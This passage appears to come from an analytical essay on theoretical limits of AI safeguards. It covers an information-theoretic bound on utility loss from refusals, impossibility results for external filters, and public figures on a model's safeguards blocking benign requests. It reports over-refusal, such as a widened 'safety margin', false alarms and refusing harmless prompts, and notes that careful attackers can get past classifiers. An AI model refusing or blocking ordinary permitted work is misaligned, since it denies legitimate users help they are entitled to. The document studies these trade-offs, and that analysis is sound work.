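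The proof divides what the user learns into two parts. The first is information about the forbidden question, which is at most $\epsilon$ for the forbidden answers plus $I_{\text{permitted}}$ for the rest. The second is information about whatever is still unknown once the forbidden question is answered, which is at most $H$.

Suppose a user's question has eight equally likely answers, so a complete answer provides 3 bits. Let $\epsilon$ be 0.1 bits and $I_{\text{permitted}}$ be zero.

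| How the user's question relates to the forbidden one | $H$ | Most the user can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden answer settles it completely | 0 bits | 0.1 bits |
| The forbidden answer settles one bit of it | 2 bits | 2.1 bits |
| The two are unrelated | 3 bits | 3 bits |

In the first row, the theorem sets a real limit on utility. A legitimate researcher who needs exactly the forbidden knowledge must lose almost all of it, whereas Chen and colleagues' theorems only capped how much a model might lose. In the last row, the formula gives 3.1 bits, which is more than there is to learn, so it places no limit on the user.

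Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences will inevitably make a model less useful to benign users. Their theorem supports this only for users whose questions overlap with forbidden ones. The guarantee also has to hold when the service can't tell users apart. A service that verified its users could apply a looser limit to some of them, just as checking credentials avoids the bound when users send identical requests.

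### Worst cases and ordinary use

These results describe attackers who do as well as possible. In the example with 100 requests, all five harmful users wrote exactly what a legitimate user would write. If three of them had openly stated a harmful purpose, the model could have refused those three without affecting anyone else. With a harm of 30 each, the full answer would then have a net value of 35 instead of −55, and the general explanation 45 instead of 27. Classifying requests is therefore useful even if a careful attacker can get past the classifier.

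The same caution applies to a computational limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety for every possible model. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a different impossibility result and notes that its theorem sets no minimum average error and doesn't determine how likely or costly a successful attack is, so developers have to measure these.

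The example should also count only the extra harm that the answer makes possible. If other tools already provide the same information, refusing makes the model less useful to legitimate users and does little to hinder attackers. Anthropic applies this reasoning to searches for software flaws. It aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and treated searching for easier ones as low-risk.

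The overall loss from dual-use requests depends on how common they are, and the public figures don't settle this. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But that figure includes false alarms on harmless requests and leaves out dual-use requests that the model answered. In a threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas ranging from cyber operations to scams. These cases show that harmful users exist, but not what share of the people asking a given question they make up. For most questions, that share could be far lower than the 5 in 100 used here.

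Some of the blocking was certainly avoidable. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around the requests it wants to stop, where it blocks many benign requests to be surer of catching dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Logan Kelly, writing on the blog of the company Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, would interrupt sessions in its coding tool about 60% less often. Part of the reduction came from fewer false alarms, which aren't necessary for limiting dual-use requests. Another part may have come from a new rule that lets the model look for software flaws, which could help attackers as well as defenders.

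The limits explain even less about over-refusal on plainly benign prompts. Refusing to explain how to stop a Linux process makes nobody safer, so the best response is a full answer at every level of harm in the table. The limits explain just as little about lost skills, since making a model worse at school mathematics takes nothing useful away from attackers.
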